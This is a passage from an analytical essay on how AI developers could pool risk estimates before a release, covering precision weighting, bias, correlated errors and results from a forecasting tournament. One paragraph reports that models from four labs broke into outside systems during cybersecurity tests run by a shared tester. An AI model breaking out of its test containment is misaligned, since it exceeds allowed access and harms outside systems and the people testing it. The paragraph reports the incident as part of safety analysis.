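The second theorem, the one Martini and Sprenger mention in their survey, requires each weight to lie between 1/N and wᵢ*. Weights can meet this condition even if they rank the estimators wrongly. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, B and C meet it, although C gets more weight than B, and the pool's noise is 0.68, below the plain average's 0.764. Weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give noise of 0.55 but satisfy only the first theorem, because the second requires B's weight to be below one third.

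The proof of the second theorem uses the fact that mean squared error is a quadratic function of the weights. The sets of weights that do at least as well as a plain average therefore form a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its points. If every corner of the range that the theorem allows is in this region, the whole range is too. So Klein and Sprenger only have to check the corners, where all members except at most one have either their optimal weight or 1/N.

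The two theorems also explain what went wrong with C's false claim. The claim raised C's weight from its correct value of 0.05, well below one third, to 0.44, well above it. That breaks the second condition, and it also breaks the first because it places C above B. Shrinking the weights halfway toward equal weights didn't restore either condition, since C still had a weight of 0.39.

The first theorem is more useful in practice because a group can apply it without knowing anyone's exact precision. If the developers agree only that A is at least twice as precise as B, and B at least twice as precise as C, they can use weights in the ratio 4:2:1. The true ratios are both four, so these weights understate the differences in precision, but the pool's noise is 0.495, slightly lower than A's alone and far lower than the plain average's. A short record may well support a rough statement like this,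 even if it is too short to set precise weights.

### Confidence in oneself and in others

Klein and Sprenger also ask what happens if members know their own precision but misjudge the group's. Each member i imagines itself in a group whose other N − 1 members all have the same variance, b², and works out the weight it would deserve there:

b² / (b² + (N − 1)σᵢ²).

Everyone uses the same b², and the group rescales the weights to sum to one. Klein and Sprenger prove that the pool's mean squared error falls as b² falls, so the pool is more accurate when the estimators have a high opinion of one another. The weights approach the optimal ones as b² approaches zero. As b² grows, each estimator thinks they deserve nearly all the weight, and after rescaling the pool is close to a plain average.

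If A, B and C assume the typical developer's noise is 2, their pool has a noise of 0.55. Assuming 1 lowers the pool's noise to 0.47, and assuming 0.5 lowers it to 0.44, which is almost the best possible. All three pools are better than the plain average, so overestimating the developers' noise wastes information but does no other harm.

The theorem covers only a misjudgement that everyone shares. Each member must still know its own σ and use it honestly, which C didn't do when it claimed 0.5. If a group suspects that some members overrate themselves, it needs to check each member's claim, since asking everyone to rate the others more highly wouldn't correct C's mistake.

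## When the most precise estimator is biased

Even if the developers knew exactly how noisy one another's estimates were, inverse-variance weights could still mislead them. The weights depend only on how much each developer's estimates scatter, and a developer that always starts from the same misleading analogy can produce consistent estimates that are wrong.

The usual measure of noise, the sample variance s², doesn't reveal this problem. It measures how far past errors lie from their own average, so an error that a team makes every time doesn't affect it. A team whose estimates had always been too low by exactly one log-odds unit would have an s² of zero and would look perfectly precise. In *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, Klein and Sprenger therefore treat a biased estimator's σ as a measure of coherence, which indicates accuracy only if the bias is relatively small.

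A group that knew the past errors could average their squares instead, which would include the bias. But nobody knows those errors for catastrophic risk.

### How bias enters the pool

Let developer i's estimate be θ + bᵢ + eᵢ, where θ is the true log-odds, bᵢ the developer's bias and eᵢ its noise. The weights sum to one, so the pooled estimate is θ + Σwᵢbᵢ + Σwᵢeᵢ. If the noise is independent, the pool's mean squared error is

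(Σwᵢbᵢ)² + Σwᵢ²σᵢ².

Inverse-variance weights minimise only the variance of the pooled estimate, not its bias. They give most weight to the developer whose estimates are least noisy, so the pooled estimate takes on most of that developer's bias.

Suppose developers A and B again have noise of 0.5 and 1, but A understates the log-odds by 1 while B is unbiased. If the true risk is 10%, A's estimates centre on about 4%.

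| Weights on A and B | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (inverse variance) | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (plain average) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 0.44 and 0.56 (best possible) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| A alone | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| B alone | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best weights come from adding A's squared bias to its variance. A's total is then 1.25 and B's is 1, so B should get slightly more weight than A, although A is four times as precise. This works because only A is biased. If both were biased, the best weights would also depend on whether the biases pointed the same way. The plain average does almost as well as the best weights because A and B happen to be about equally accurate overall.

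If A's bias is b, the mean squared error is 0.64b² + 0.20 with inverse-variance weights and 0.25b² + 0.31 with a plain average. The plain average has the lower error once b exceeds about 0.54. A bias of that size is not extreme, since it would make a true risk of 10% look like 6%.

The group wouldn't see any of this in its own figures. It would report a noise of 0.45 for the pool, but the typical error is 0.92 (the square root of 0.84). If the true risk were one log-odds unit above the action line, the weighted pool would wrongly point to release 33% of the time, compared with 1.3% if A were unbiased.

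### A quarter of a million responses a week

Opinion surveys show the same effect on a large scale. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys that tracked how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between January and May 2021. Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000. By May, Delphi-Facebook overstated uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The third survey, a panel of about 1,000 people, stayed close to the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

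More responses reduce noise, but they don't correct for a sample that differs from the population. With simple random sampling and uptake of about 60%, 250,000 responses would give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so an error of 17 points would be almost impossible. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the largest survey was no more accurate than a random sample of about ten people. They call this the "Big Data Paradox", in which a larger sample makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

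Inverse-variance weighting would have given a less accurate estimate from these surveys than a plain average. Treating sampling noise as the only error would make each survey's weight proportional to its number of responses. Delphi-Facebook would get 77% of the weight, Household Pulse 23% and the small, accurate panel 0.3%, and the pooled estimate would overstate uptake by about 16 points. A plain average would overstate it by about 10. The panel should have had nearly all the weight, but that could be known only by comparing the surveys with the CDC's figures.

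### A known bias and an unknown one

If the group knows A's bias, it can subtract that bias from A's estimate. A's 4% becomes 10%, and the inverse-variance weights are optimal again. Estimating the correction from past errors adds a little noise. With nine past cases, the correction would have a standard error of 0.17 and would add only 0.03 to A's variance.

More often, a group will suspect a bias without knowing its size or direction. Let τ be the standard deviation of the biases that the group considers possible for a developer, centred on zero. The expected squared bias is then τ². If the developers' biases are independent, each weight should be proportional to

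1/(σᵢ² + τᵢ²).

Collecting more data reduces σ² but not τ². A developer that runs n independent assessments by the same method reduces its noise variance to σ²/n, but its effective precision can never exceed 1/τ². The table shows A's weight when B is known to be unbiased and has noise of 1.

| A's noise | A's bias ignored | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 (4 times the data) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
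| 0.05 (100 times the data) | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| No noise | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With τ = 1, A can never get more than half the weight. If B's bias is equally uncertain, A can get at most two thirds. In general, if two developers have the same τ and B is the noisier one, the ratio of A's weight to B's should never exceed 1 + σ_B²/τ². A group that thinks large biases are plausible should therefore keep its weights fairly close to equal, even if it has measured everyone's noise perfectly.

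An unknown bias raises the expected risk, as noise does. If A's raw reading is 1% and the prior is flat, noise of 0.5 alone gives an expected risk of 1.1%. Adding an unknown bias with a τ of 1 raises it to about 1.8%.

For a single decision, an unknown bias has the same effect as extra noise. Over a series of releases, noise will make A too cautious sometimes and too bold at other times, while a bias will push A in the same direction every time.

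### Can disagreement reveal the bias?

The group might hope to learn A's bias by comparing A with B. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine a small randomised trial, which is unbiased but noisy, with a large set of patient records, which gives a precise but possibly biased estimate because treated and untreated patients differ in other ways. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods for combining the two, all of which use the gap between the estimates to judge the bias.

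The gap between the two estimates is a poor guide to the bias because it contains the noise of both. For A and B, the gap's standard deviation is √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12, so a bias of 1 is too small to distinguish from noise. Oberst and colleagues point out that if the two sources are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity from the unbiased source.

Their simplest method puts the squared gap in the place of the squared bias in the formula for the best weights. With A and B, A's weight becomes

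1 / ((x_A − x_B)² + 0.25 + 1).

If A estimates 4% and B estimates 10%, A's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.45, and the pooled risk rises from 4.8% to 6.7%. If the threshold for action is 6%, this reverses the decision. The next table compares the method's mean squared error with that of the simpler rules.

| Rule | A unbiased | Bias of 1 | Bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.20 | 0.84 | 5.96 |
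| Plain average | 0.31 | 0.56 | 2.56 |
| Weights based on the gap | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| B alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weights based on the gap protect well against a very large bias, because it shows clearly in the gap. They do little about a bias of 1, and they lose much of A's value if A is unbiased. Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two equally noisy sources. Their simplest method beat the unbiased source alone only when the bias was below about two standard errors. Most methods did worst at three to five standard errors, where a bias does real damage but is still hard to detect. They also explain that no method can beat the unbiased source at every level of bias.

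The medical researchers know which of their sources is unbiased, but AI developers don't. If A is accurate and B is too optimistic, the same formula would wrongly shift weight from A to B.

### When precision weights still help

Klein and Sprenger prove a theorem about when weighting remains worthwhile despite bias. Suppose the weights satisfy one of their two conditions for beating a plain average without bias. They will still beat it with bias if

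(Σwᵢbᵢ)² < (Σbᵢ/N)².

Weighting then reduces both the squared bias and the variance. In the opposite direction, weighting is certain to do worse than a plain average if

(Σwᵢbᵢ)² > (Σbᵢ/N)² + Σσᵢ²/N².

The right-hand side is the plain average's mean squared error, so this condition holds when the weighted pool's squared bias alone exceeds that error. A and B meet it, since 0.64 is greater than 0.56. When neither condition holds, the theorem doesn't determine which method is better. This would happen if A's bias were 0.7, and only the full calculation would show that the plain average is better.

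A corollary covers groups whose members all err in the same direction. Weighting helps if the members with more weight are also the less biased ones. (The manuscript prints this inequality the wrong way round. If A overstated the log-odds by 1 and B were unbiased, A and B would satisfy the printed version, and weighting would still do worse.)

The case for weighting therefore depends on whether consistent developers also tend to be less biased. Careful testing could reduce both scatter and bias. But a developer can also become consistent by always using the same checklist, which reduces scatter without reducing bias. A measured σ doesn't show which has happened.

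Biases in opposite directions are another reason to use equal weights. Klein and Sprenger describe an environmentalist and a company employee who honestly assess the same industrial project and share all their information, but still reach very different estimates. If A understates the log-odds by 1 and B overstates them by 1, equal weights cancel the bias and give a mean squared error of 0.31, while inverse-variance weights leave a bias of −0.6 and give a mean squared error of 0.56.

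### A bias that everyone shares

When every developer has the same bias b, the pool's bias is also b, whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to 1. If A and B both understate the log-odds by 1, the mean squared error is 1.20 with inverse-variance weights and 1.31 with a plain average. The difference of 0.11 would be the same without the bias. Klein and Sprenger prove this in general and conclude that giving experts more weight doesn't multiply a shared bias. Weighting doesn't reduce a shared bias either, and in this example that bias accounts for most of the error under both rules.

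Shared biases are common among experts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and they had the same biases as the general public despite strong incentives to be accurate. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements, which no reweighting of the officials could have done. (Developers may also share errors that vary from one system to the next, which pooling can't fully remove either.)

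### Agreement among physicists

A developer's repeated estimates centre on θ + b, and their scatter doesn't depend on b. If A's results cluster around 4%, the true risk could be 4% and A unbiased, or it could be about 10% and A too low by 1 in log-odds. Both possibilities would produce the same data. Agreement between developers is slightly better evidence, because it makes very different biases unlikely, but it can't rule out a bias they share.

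Measurements of the speed of light are a well-documented example. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how those made between 1935 and 1941 settled on a value about 17 km/s too low. The results below are in km/s.

| Measurement | Value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 |
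| Value adopted in 1957 | 299,792.5 | 0.4 |

The first of these used a rotating mirror and almost 3,000 observations. Anderson and Hüttel used an electrical method. Pooling the four results by inverse variance gives 299,773 with a standard error of 4.6, which is wrong by about four standard errors. Three of the individual results were off by only one or two of their own standard errors. Pooling reduced the stated error but left the bias almost unchanged.

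The physicist Raymond Birge had recommended a value of 299,776 km/s for the speed of light, with an error of 4 km/s. Looking back in 1957, he found that eight results from four different methods had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. His explanation was that a new experiment usually starts with many faults, and that the investigator looks for them until the result is close to the accepted value and then stops.

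A developer could make the same mistake with a risk estimate. Suppose B makes three independent assessments, each with noise of 1, finds some reason to reject the two higher ones and reports the lowest. Its reports would have a bias of −0.85, and their noise would fall from 1 to 0.75 because the lowest of three results varies less than a single result. B would look 1.8 times as precise, so an inverse-variance pool would give it more weight. If the true risk were one log-odds unit above the action line, B would have a 40% chance of wrongly favouring release, the same as the chance that at least one of three naive developers with one assessment each would do so.

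### How often stated errors are too small

The same thing happened with other physical constants. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) begins with Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was wrong by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. The paper also describes six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well until 1973. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found the experimental reason.

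Henrion and Fischhoff measured how common such errors are with a "surprise index". *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) defines it as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. If errors are normally distributed and their standard deviations are reported correctly, the share should be about 2%. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, Henrion and Fischhoff found 7% among 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

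These figures give a rough idea of how large τ might be. If errors are normal and the newer values are exact, a surprise index of 14% means that the true errors were about 1.6 times as large as the stated ones. Unrecorded bias would then have a spread of about 1.2 times the stated error, or about 0.8 times for an index of 7%.

Bias may explain only some of the surprises, because a few very large random errors would have a similar effect. Hammitt and Shlyakhter model the errors by letting the ratio of true to stated error vary from case to case, which produces many more extreme errors than a normal distribution. Readers of Overcoming Bias also suggested that journals might prefer unusual results, though someone replied that physicists publish almost all studies of this kind.

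If everyone's true error is 1.6 times the stated error, the relative weights stay the same, but the group is too confident in its pooled estimate. The weights become wrong when bias doesn't shrink along with noise, which is more likely when a developer has become precise by repeating one method. Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that laboratories often based their stated errors on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions, and that their results then differed from one another by large multiples of those errors.

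### What can reveal bias

Official records showed the bias in the vaccine surveys, and radar showed the bias in the accepted speed of light. Engineers guiding aircraft by radar in the Second World War found that the accepted speed gave systematically wrong positions. In 1949 Carl Aslakson compared radar distances with distances surveyed on the ground and obtained a speed of 299,792.4 km/s. In both cases, people could check the estimates against data that the original method did not influence.

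Isaac argues that Aslakson's discrepancy stood out only because the radar measurements were so consistent. Bias is likewise easier to detect in a precise developer's estimates than in a noisy one's, provided that the true risk is known for some cases. A few such cases would make A's bias of 1 obvious, while the same bias in C, with noise of 2, could go unnoticed for a long time.

AI developers have no benchmark for the probability of catastrophe itself. They could test parts of their method, for example by asking an outside group to plant a dangerous flaw in a model and seeing whether the usual assessment finds it. Such a test could expose a team that regularly misses dangers, but it couldn't show that the team's final estimate is right, because that also depends on judgements about what would happen after release.

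Another approach is to keep investigators from steering towards an expected answer. Physicists who measured the magnetism of the muon, a short-lived particle, had an outsider secretly change the speed of the clock that recorded their data. Six groups then analysed the data with further hidden shifts, and removed the last shift only after deciding to publish. Isaac says this turns the researchers' bias into noise. Developers could get part of the benefit by committing to a method and a number of assessments before they see any risk figure. They should also write down their own estimates before they see anyone else's, because Birge's account suggests that even very different methods can converge on a wrong answer if everybody knows the accepted answer.

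### An optimist with sole authority

Letting the most precise developer decide alone looked like a good remedy for the unilateralist's curse when nobody was biased. The table uses developers A, B and C again, with noise of 0.5, 1 and 2, an action line of 6% and a true risk of 14.8%. It shows how often each rule leads to a wrongful release when A is unbiased and when A understates the log-odds by 1.

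| Rule | A unbiased | A too low by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts on its own estimate | 43% | 71% |
| A decides alone | 2.3% | 50% |
| Inverse-variance weights | 1.1% | 29% |
| Majority vote | 5.7% | 23% |
| Plain average | 9.5% | 19% |

A's bias almost reverses the order of the four group rules. The plain average was the worst and is now the best, because it gives A the least influence. Inverse-variance weights still do better than leaving the decision to A, but both now do worse than a majority vote. Leaving the decision to A is now also worse than the original curse among three unbiased naive developers, at 50% compared with 43%. Letting all three act naively when A is biased would be worse still, because A would release in the same cases and B and C would add their own mistakes.

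If developer A's risk estimates are too low by 1 in log-odds, giving A authority has the same effect as giving it to an unbiased developer and raising the action line from 6% to 14.8%. The group would have adopted a much more permissive policy without discussing it. If A's estimates were too high by 1 instead, the effective line would fall to 2.3%, and the group would lose many beneficial releases.

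Greater precision can even make an estimator that underestimates risk more dangerous. If A's estimates were too low by 1.5 on average, they would centre below the action line although the true risk is above it. Relying on A would then lead to a wrong release 69% of the time with noise of 1, 84% with noise of 0.5, and practically always with noise of 0.1.

The thresholds for acting without communication offer no protection either. Under them, the noisiest developers correct most and the most precise one hardly at all, so an optimistic A would still act almost as if it were alone. B and C could not prevent the release even if they saw the danger clearly, because their restraint would not stop A from acting unilaterally.

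## When developers share the same errors

The weights so far assume that each developer's noise is independent of the others'. Independence is unlikely if developers run the same benchmarks, hire the same testers and read the same research. A flaw in a shared test could make all of them underestimate the risk of one system and overestimate the risk of another. Such errors average out over many systems, unlike a constant bias, but not over several developers' estimates of the same system.

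### One tester, four developers

In 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the press reported these for months as separate breakouts. All four developers had used the same outside tester, Irregular. Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces the disclosures to a single test scenario. Its staff had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website, and the test environment had internet access. Treating the four disclosures as independent signs of danger would have counted one faulty set-up four times.

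The fault was in containment, not in anyone's risk estimate. But a shared tester could pass on other faults just as easily. If its scenarios miss a kind of attack, every client will get the same false reassurance. Irregular isn't the only shared tester. OpenAI (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models along with another developer's.

Developers' errors may be correlated even when they use different tests. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, models each expert's judgement as a weighted average of several cues, plus random error. The correlation among the cues is especially important, because two experts who rely on different cues will still agree closely if those cues are highly correlated, as the results of two benchmarks with similar weaknesses might be.

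### Weights for two correlated estimates

Let ρ be the correlation between two developers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always move together. If the first developer has weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the pool is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) = σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂,

so the best weight for the first developer is

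w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit this result to Bates and Granger (1969). When ρ = 0, it reduces to inverse-variance weighting. The noisier developer's weight reaches zero when ρ equals the smaller σ divided by the larger, and becomes negative when ρ is larger than that.

For developers B and C, with noise of 1 and 2, C's weight is 0.2 if their errors are independent, (1 − 1)/(5 − 2) = 0 at ρ = 0.5, and (1 − 1.6)/(5 − 3.2) = −0.33 at ρ = 0.8. For A and C, with noise of 0.5 and 2, C's weight reaches zero at only ρ = 0.25.

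At ρ = 0.5, C's error is B's error plus noise of its own, so C's estimate adds nothing to B's. At ρ = 0.8, C's error is on average 1.6 times B's, plus noise. This could happen if both rely on a flawed benchmark but B partly corrects for the flaw with private tests. When the benchmark understates the risk, C's estimate will usually fall further below the truth than B's. If C's estimate is well below B's, both are probably too low, and the best estimate is higher than either.

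Suppose B estimates the risk at 5% and C at 1%, a gap of 1.65 in log-odds. With ρ = 0.8, B's estimate is probably too low by a third of that gap, or 0.55. Adding 0.55 to B's log-odds gives a pooled risk of 8.4%, compared with 3.6% if the errors were independent. If the action line is 6%, the group should release the system if ρ is below about 0.64 and hold it back if ρ is higher.

### The danger of guessing the correlation

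The table shows the pool's actual noise when B and C use weights that may be wrong for the true correlation.

| Weights on B and C | True ρ = 0 | True ρ = 0.5 | True ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (best for ρ = 0) | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 1 and 0 (best for ρ = 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 and −0.33 (best for ρ = 0.8) | 1.49 | 1.15 | 0.89 |

Wrongly assuming a high correlation is the worst mistake here. The negative weight amplifies B's noise and adds some of C's instead of making the two cancel out. Ignoring C does little harm in any column.

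A short record gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the group had observed a correlation of 0.5 over nine past cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about −0.25 to 0.87. C's best weight could then be anywhere from 0.25 to −0.5. The weights are even less stable when two developers are about equally noisy and their errors are highly correlated. With ρ at 0.95 and the first developer's noise at 1, the second developer's weight is −0.38 if its noise is 1.1 and 1.45 if its noise is 0.9. Feng and colleagues describe the same instability in financial forecasting, where small errors in the estimated covariances can change the weights a lot.

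Negative weights also create a strange incentive. If C knew its estimate counted negatively, it could secure a release by reporting a higher risk than it believed.

### Forbidding negative weights

Forecasters usually avoid these problems by requiring every weight to be at least zero. At ρ = 0.8, this would give B all the weight and raise the noise from 0.89 to 1.00. Zou and colleagues compare such constraints. Their upper bound on the combined forecast's error is infinite if the weights only have to sum to one. Requiring non-negative weights as well makes the bound finite but usually adds some bias.

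Radchenko and colleagues show that setting negative weights to zero helps mainly by making the estimated weights more stable. In their simulations, zero was rarely the best threshold. They then used forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to test a method that chooses the threshold from the data. Compared with equal weights, it improved forecasts by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for growth and more than 20% for unemployment.

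*Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (2023) proposes a cap on the sum of the weights' absolute values. A cap of 1 rules out negative weights, and evidence from finance favours caps between 1.5 and 2.5. With a cap of 1.5, B and C could have weights of 1.25 and −0.25. Their pool's noise would be 0.90 if ρ really were 0.8, but 1.35 if their errors were independent. AI developers can't check whether a negative weight is helping, so a minimum weight of zero would be safer.

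### How many independent experts?

Suppose J developers all have noise σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Their plain average has a variance of σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J, whereas n developers with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent experts,

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Broomell and Budescu attribute this formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985). Five equally noisy developers with ρ = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. As J grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so adding more such developers can never raise the equivalent number of independent ones above 1.7.

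A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for experts. Broomell and Budescu cite an average of 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine staff who forecast the magazine's advertising pages, and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. However, experts' judgements can be correlated because they are accurate, so their errors may be less correlated than these figures.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated errors are among AI models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. The study measured errors in right-or-wrong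 verdicts, and errors in numerical risk estimates could be more or less correlated.

Shared errors greatly weaken the claim that many noisy developers can outweigh a precise one. Four developers like B can match A's precision if their errors are independent, but it takes six if their errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, and sixteen at 0.2. At 0.25 or above, no number is enough. If A is pooled with 99 developers like B, A should get 4% of the weight when all the errors are independent. That rises to 71% if the 99 developers' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another but are independent of A's. If A's errors also have a correlation of 0.6 with theirs, the 99 shouldn't get any positive weight.

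Shared errors are also easy to mistake for precision, because they bring the estimates closer together. Estimates from five developers with noise of 1 and ρ = 0.6 would typically differ from one another as if their noise were 0.63. A group that judged noise by this spread would put the noise of its average at 0.28, when it is 0.82.

Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also make pooling a weaker remedy. In one example, five naive developers each have noise of 1, and the true risk is one log-odds unit above the action line. The chance of a wrongful release falls from 58% with independent errors to 38% at ρ = 0.6, because the lowest estimate is less extreme when the estimates move together. Over the same change in correlation, the chance that their plain average wrongly favours release rises from 1.3% to 11%.

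### When the noisier estimate should count for more

Adding a sixth developer with the same noise and the same correlation with the other five raises the equivalent number only from 1.47 to 1.50. C, with noise of 2 but independent errors, would instead add a precision of 0.25, more than eight times as much. According to Broomell and Budescu, Hogarth (1978) reached a similar conclusion about experts in general, that adding those who lower the group's average correlation can be better than adding the most accurate individuals.

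An independent developer should get more weight than any single member of a correlated group if its variance is less than 1 + (J − 1)ρ times theirs. For the five correlated developers, this factor is 3.4, so an independent developer should get more weight than any of them if its noise is below 1.84. C's noise is just over that limit, so C should get 15% of the weight and each of the five 17%. Inverse-variance weights would give C only 5%.

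Developers' estimates can have a low correlation even when they don't draw on independent evidence. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts' judgements become less correlated when they contain more random error. A developer that disagrees with all the others may have a different source of evidence, or it may just be erratic.

Before setting any weights, the group could ask which tests each estimate depends on. If several developers received the same result from the same tester, that result should count only once, as a shared prior should.

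### Klein and Sprenger's correlation theorem

*Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* gives a condition under which unequal weights still beat a plain average despite correlated errors. The estimates must be unbiased, and the weights must satisfy one of the two conditions that Klein and Sprenger set for independent errors. In addition, members with more weight must covary less with the rest of the group. If wᵢ is at least as large as wⱼ, then for any third member k,

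Cov(j, k) ≥ Cov(i, k) ≥ 0.

Klein and Sprenger first assume that every pair of estimates has the same covariance, γ. Shared errors then add γ(1 − Σwᵢ²) to the pool's variance. Since Σwᵢ² is smallest when all weights are equal, unequal weights reduce this part of the variance too. They then show that equal covariances are the least favourable case for weighting.

The condition is easier to meet than it looks, because a covariance is the correlation multiplied by both σs, so a precise developer's small σ keeps its covariances small. If every pair among A, B and C has a correlation of 0.5, inverse-variance weights meet the condition and give a pool with noise of 0.56, compared with 0.99 for the plain average. But A alone has noise of 0.5, so a pool that ignores the correlation can be worse than its best member. The theorem guarantees only an improvement on the plain average.

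A second part of the theorem covers a subgroup whose errors are correlated with one another but not with anyone else's. Weighting still performs better if the condition holds within the subgroup and its members' average weight is no higher than the whole group's.

Inverse-variance weighting can do worse than a plain average when the more precise developers share errors. Suppose D and E have noise of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, while F has noise of 1.3 and independent errors. Inverse-variance weights give D and E 39% each and F 23%, and the pooled estimate has noise of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the plain average. The best weights are 32% each for D and E and 36% for F, so F gets the largest weight even though it is the noisiest.

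Different AI models seem to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If developers use the best available models to assess risk, their assessments may therefore be wrong in the same cases.

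The results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that accuracy can still matter more than independence. Adding five open models, which were right 66% of the time on average, to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%, although they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

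## What published AI risk estimates can and cannot support

Setting precision weights requires, besides the risk estimates themselves, knowing how noisy each estimator is and having some idea of its biases and the errors it shares with the others. A 2022 forecasting tournament is a good place to look for this information because it collected both long-run estimates of AI risk and shorter-run forecasts that people could later check.

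### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. Some were specialists in these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, whose records of accuracy came mostly from events less than two years away. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages, which the institute designed to encourage accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

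The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Few participants changed their minds, although the institute offered money for persuading others. They had months to read one another's arguments, so most of the disagreement probably didn't come from evidence only one side had seen. That makes averaging the two medians more reasonable than combining them as independent evidence.

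### How far the answer depends on the weights

On the log-odds scale the AI medians are −3.48 for experts and −5.57 for superforecasters, a gap of 2.09. If we treat each group as a single estimator, the pooled risk is as follows. (These pools are illustrations and not findings of the tournament.)

| Weight on experts | Weight on superforecasters | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1% |
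| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0% |

One group needs only half the other's noise to get four times the weight, as with developers A and B. Reversing that four-to-one ratio more than triples the pooled risk. If the threshold for holding back were 1%, the pooled risk would cross it when the experts' weight passed 47%, so equal weights would only just favour holding back. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds would give a pooled risk of 1.7%.

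A developer couldn't use any of these figures directly to decide on a release, because they cover everything AI might do before 2100. The figures do show how much evidence about precision someone would need to set the weights.

### Weights from a track record

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. These results don't justify giving more weight to superforecasters than to experts, or the reverse.

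The record supports some kind of pooling, since the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

A group could also ignore the labels and weight each person by their own accuracy. But the institute found that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. The effect on the pool follows from an identity. For N people with estimates xᵢ, an average estimate x̄ and weights that sum to one,

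Σwᵢxᵢ = x̄ + N × Cov(wᵢ, xᵢ).

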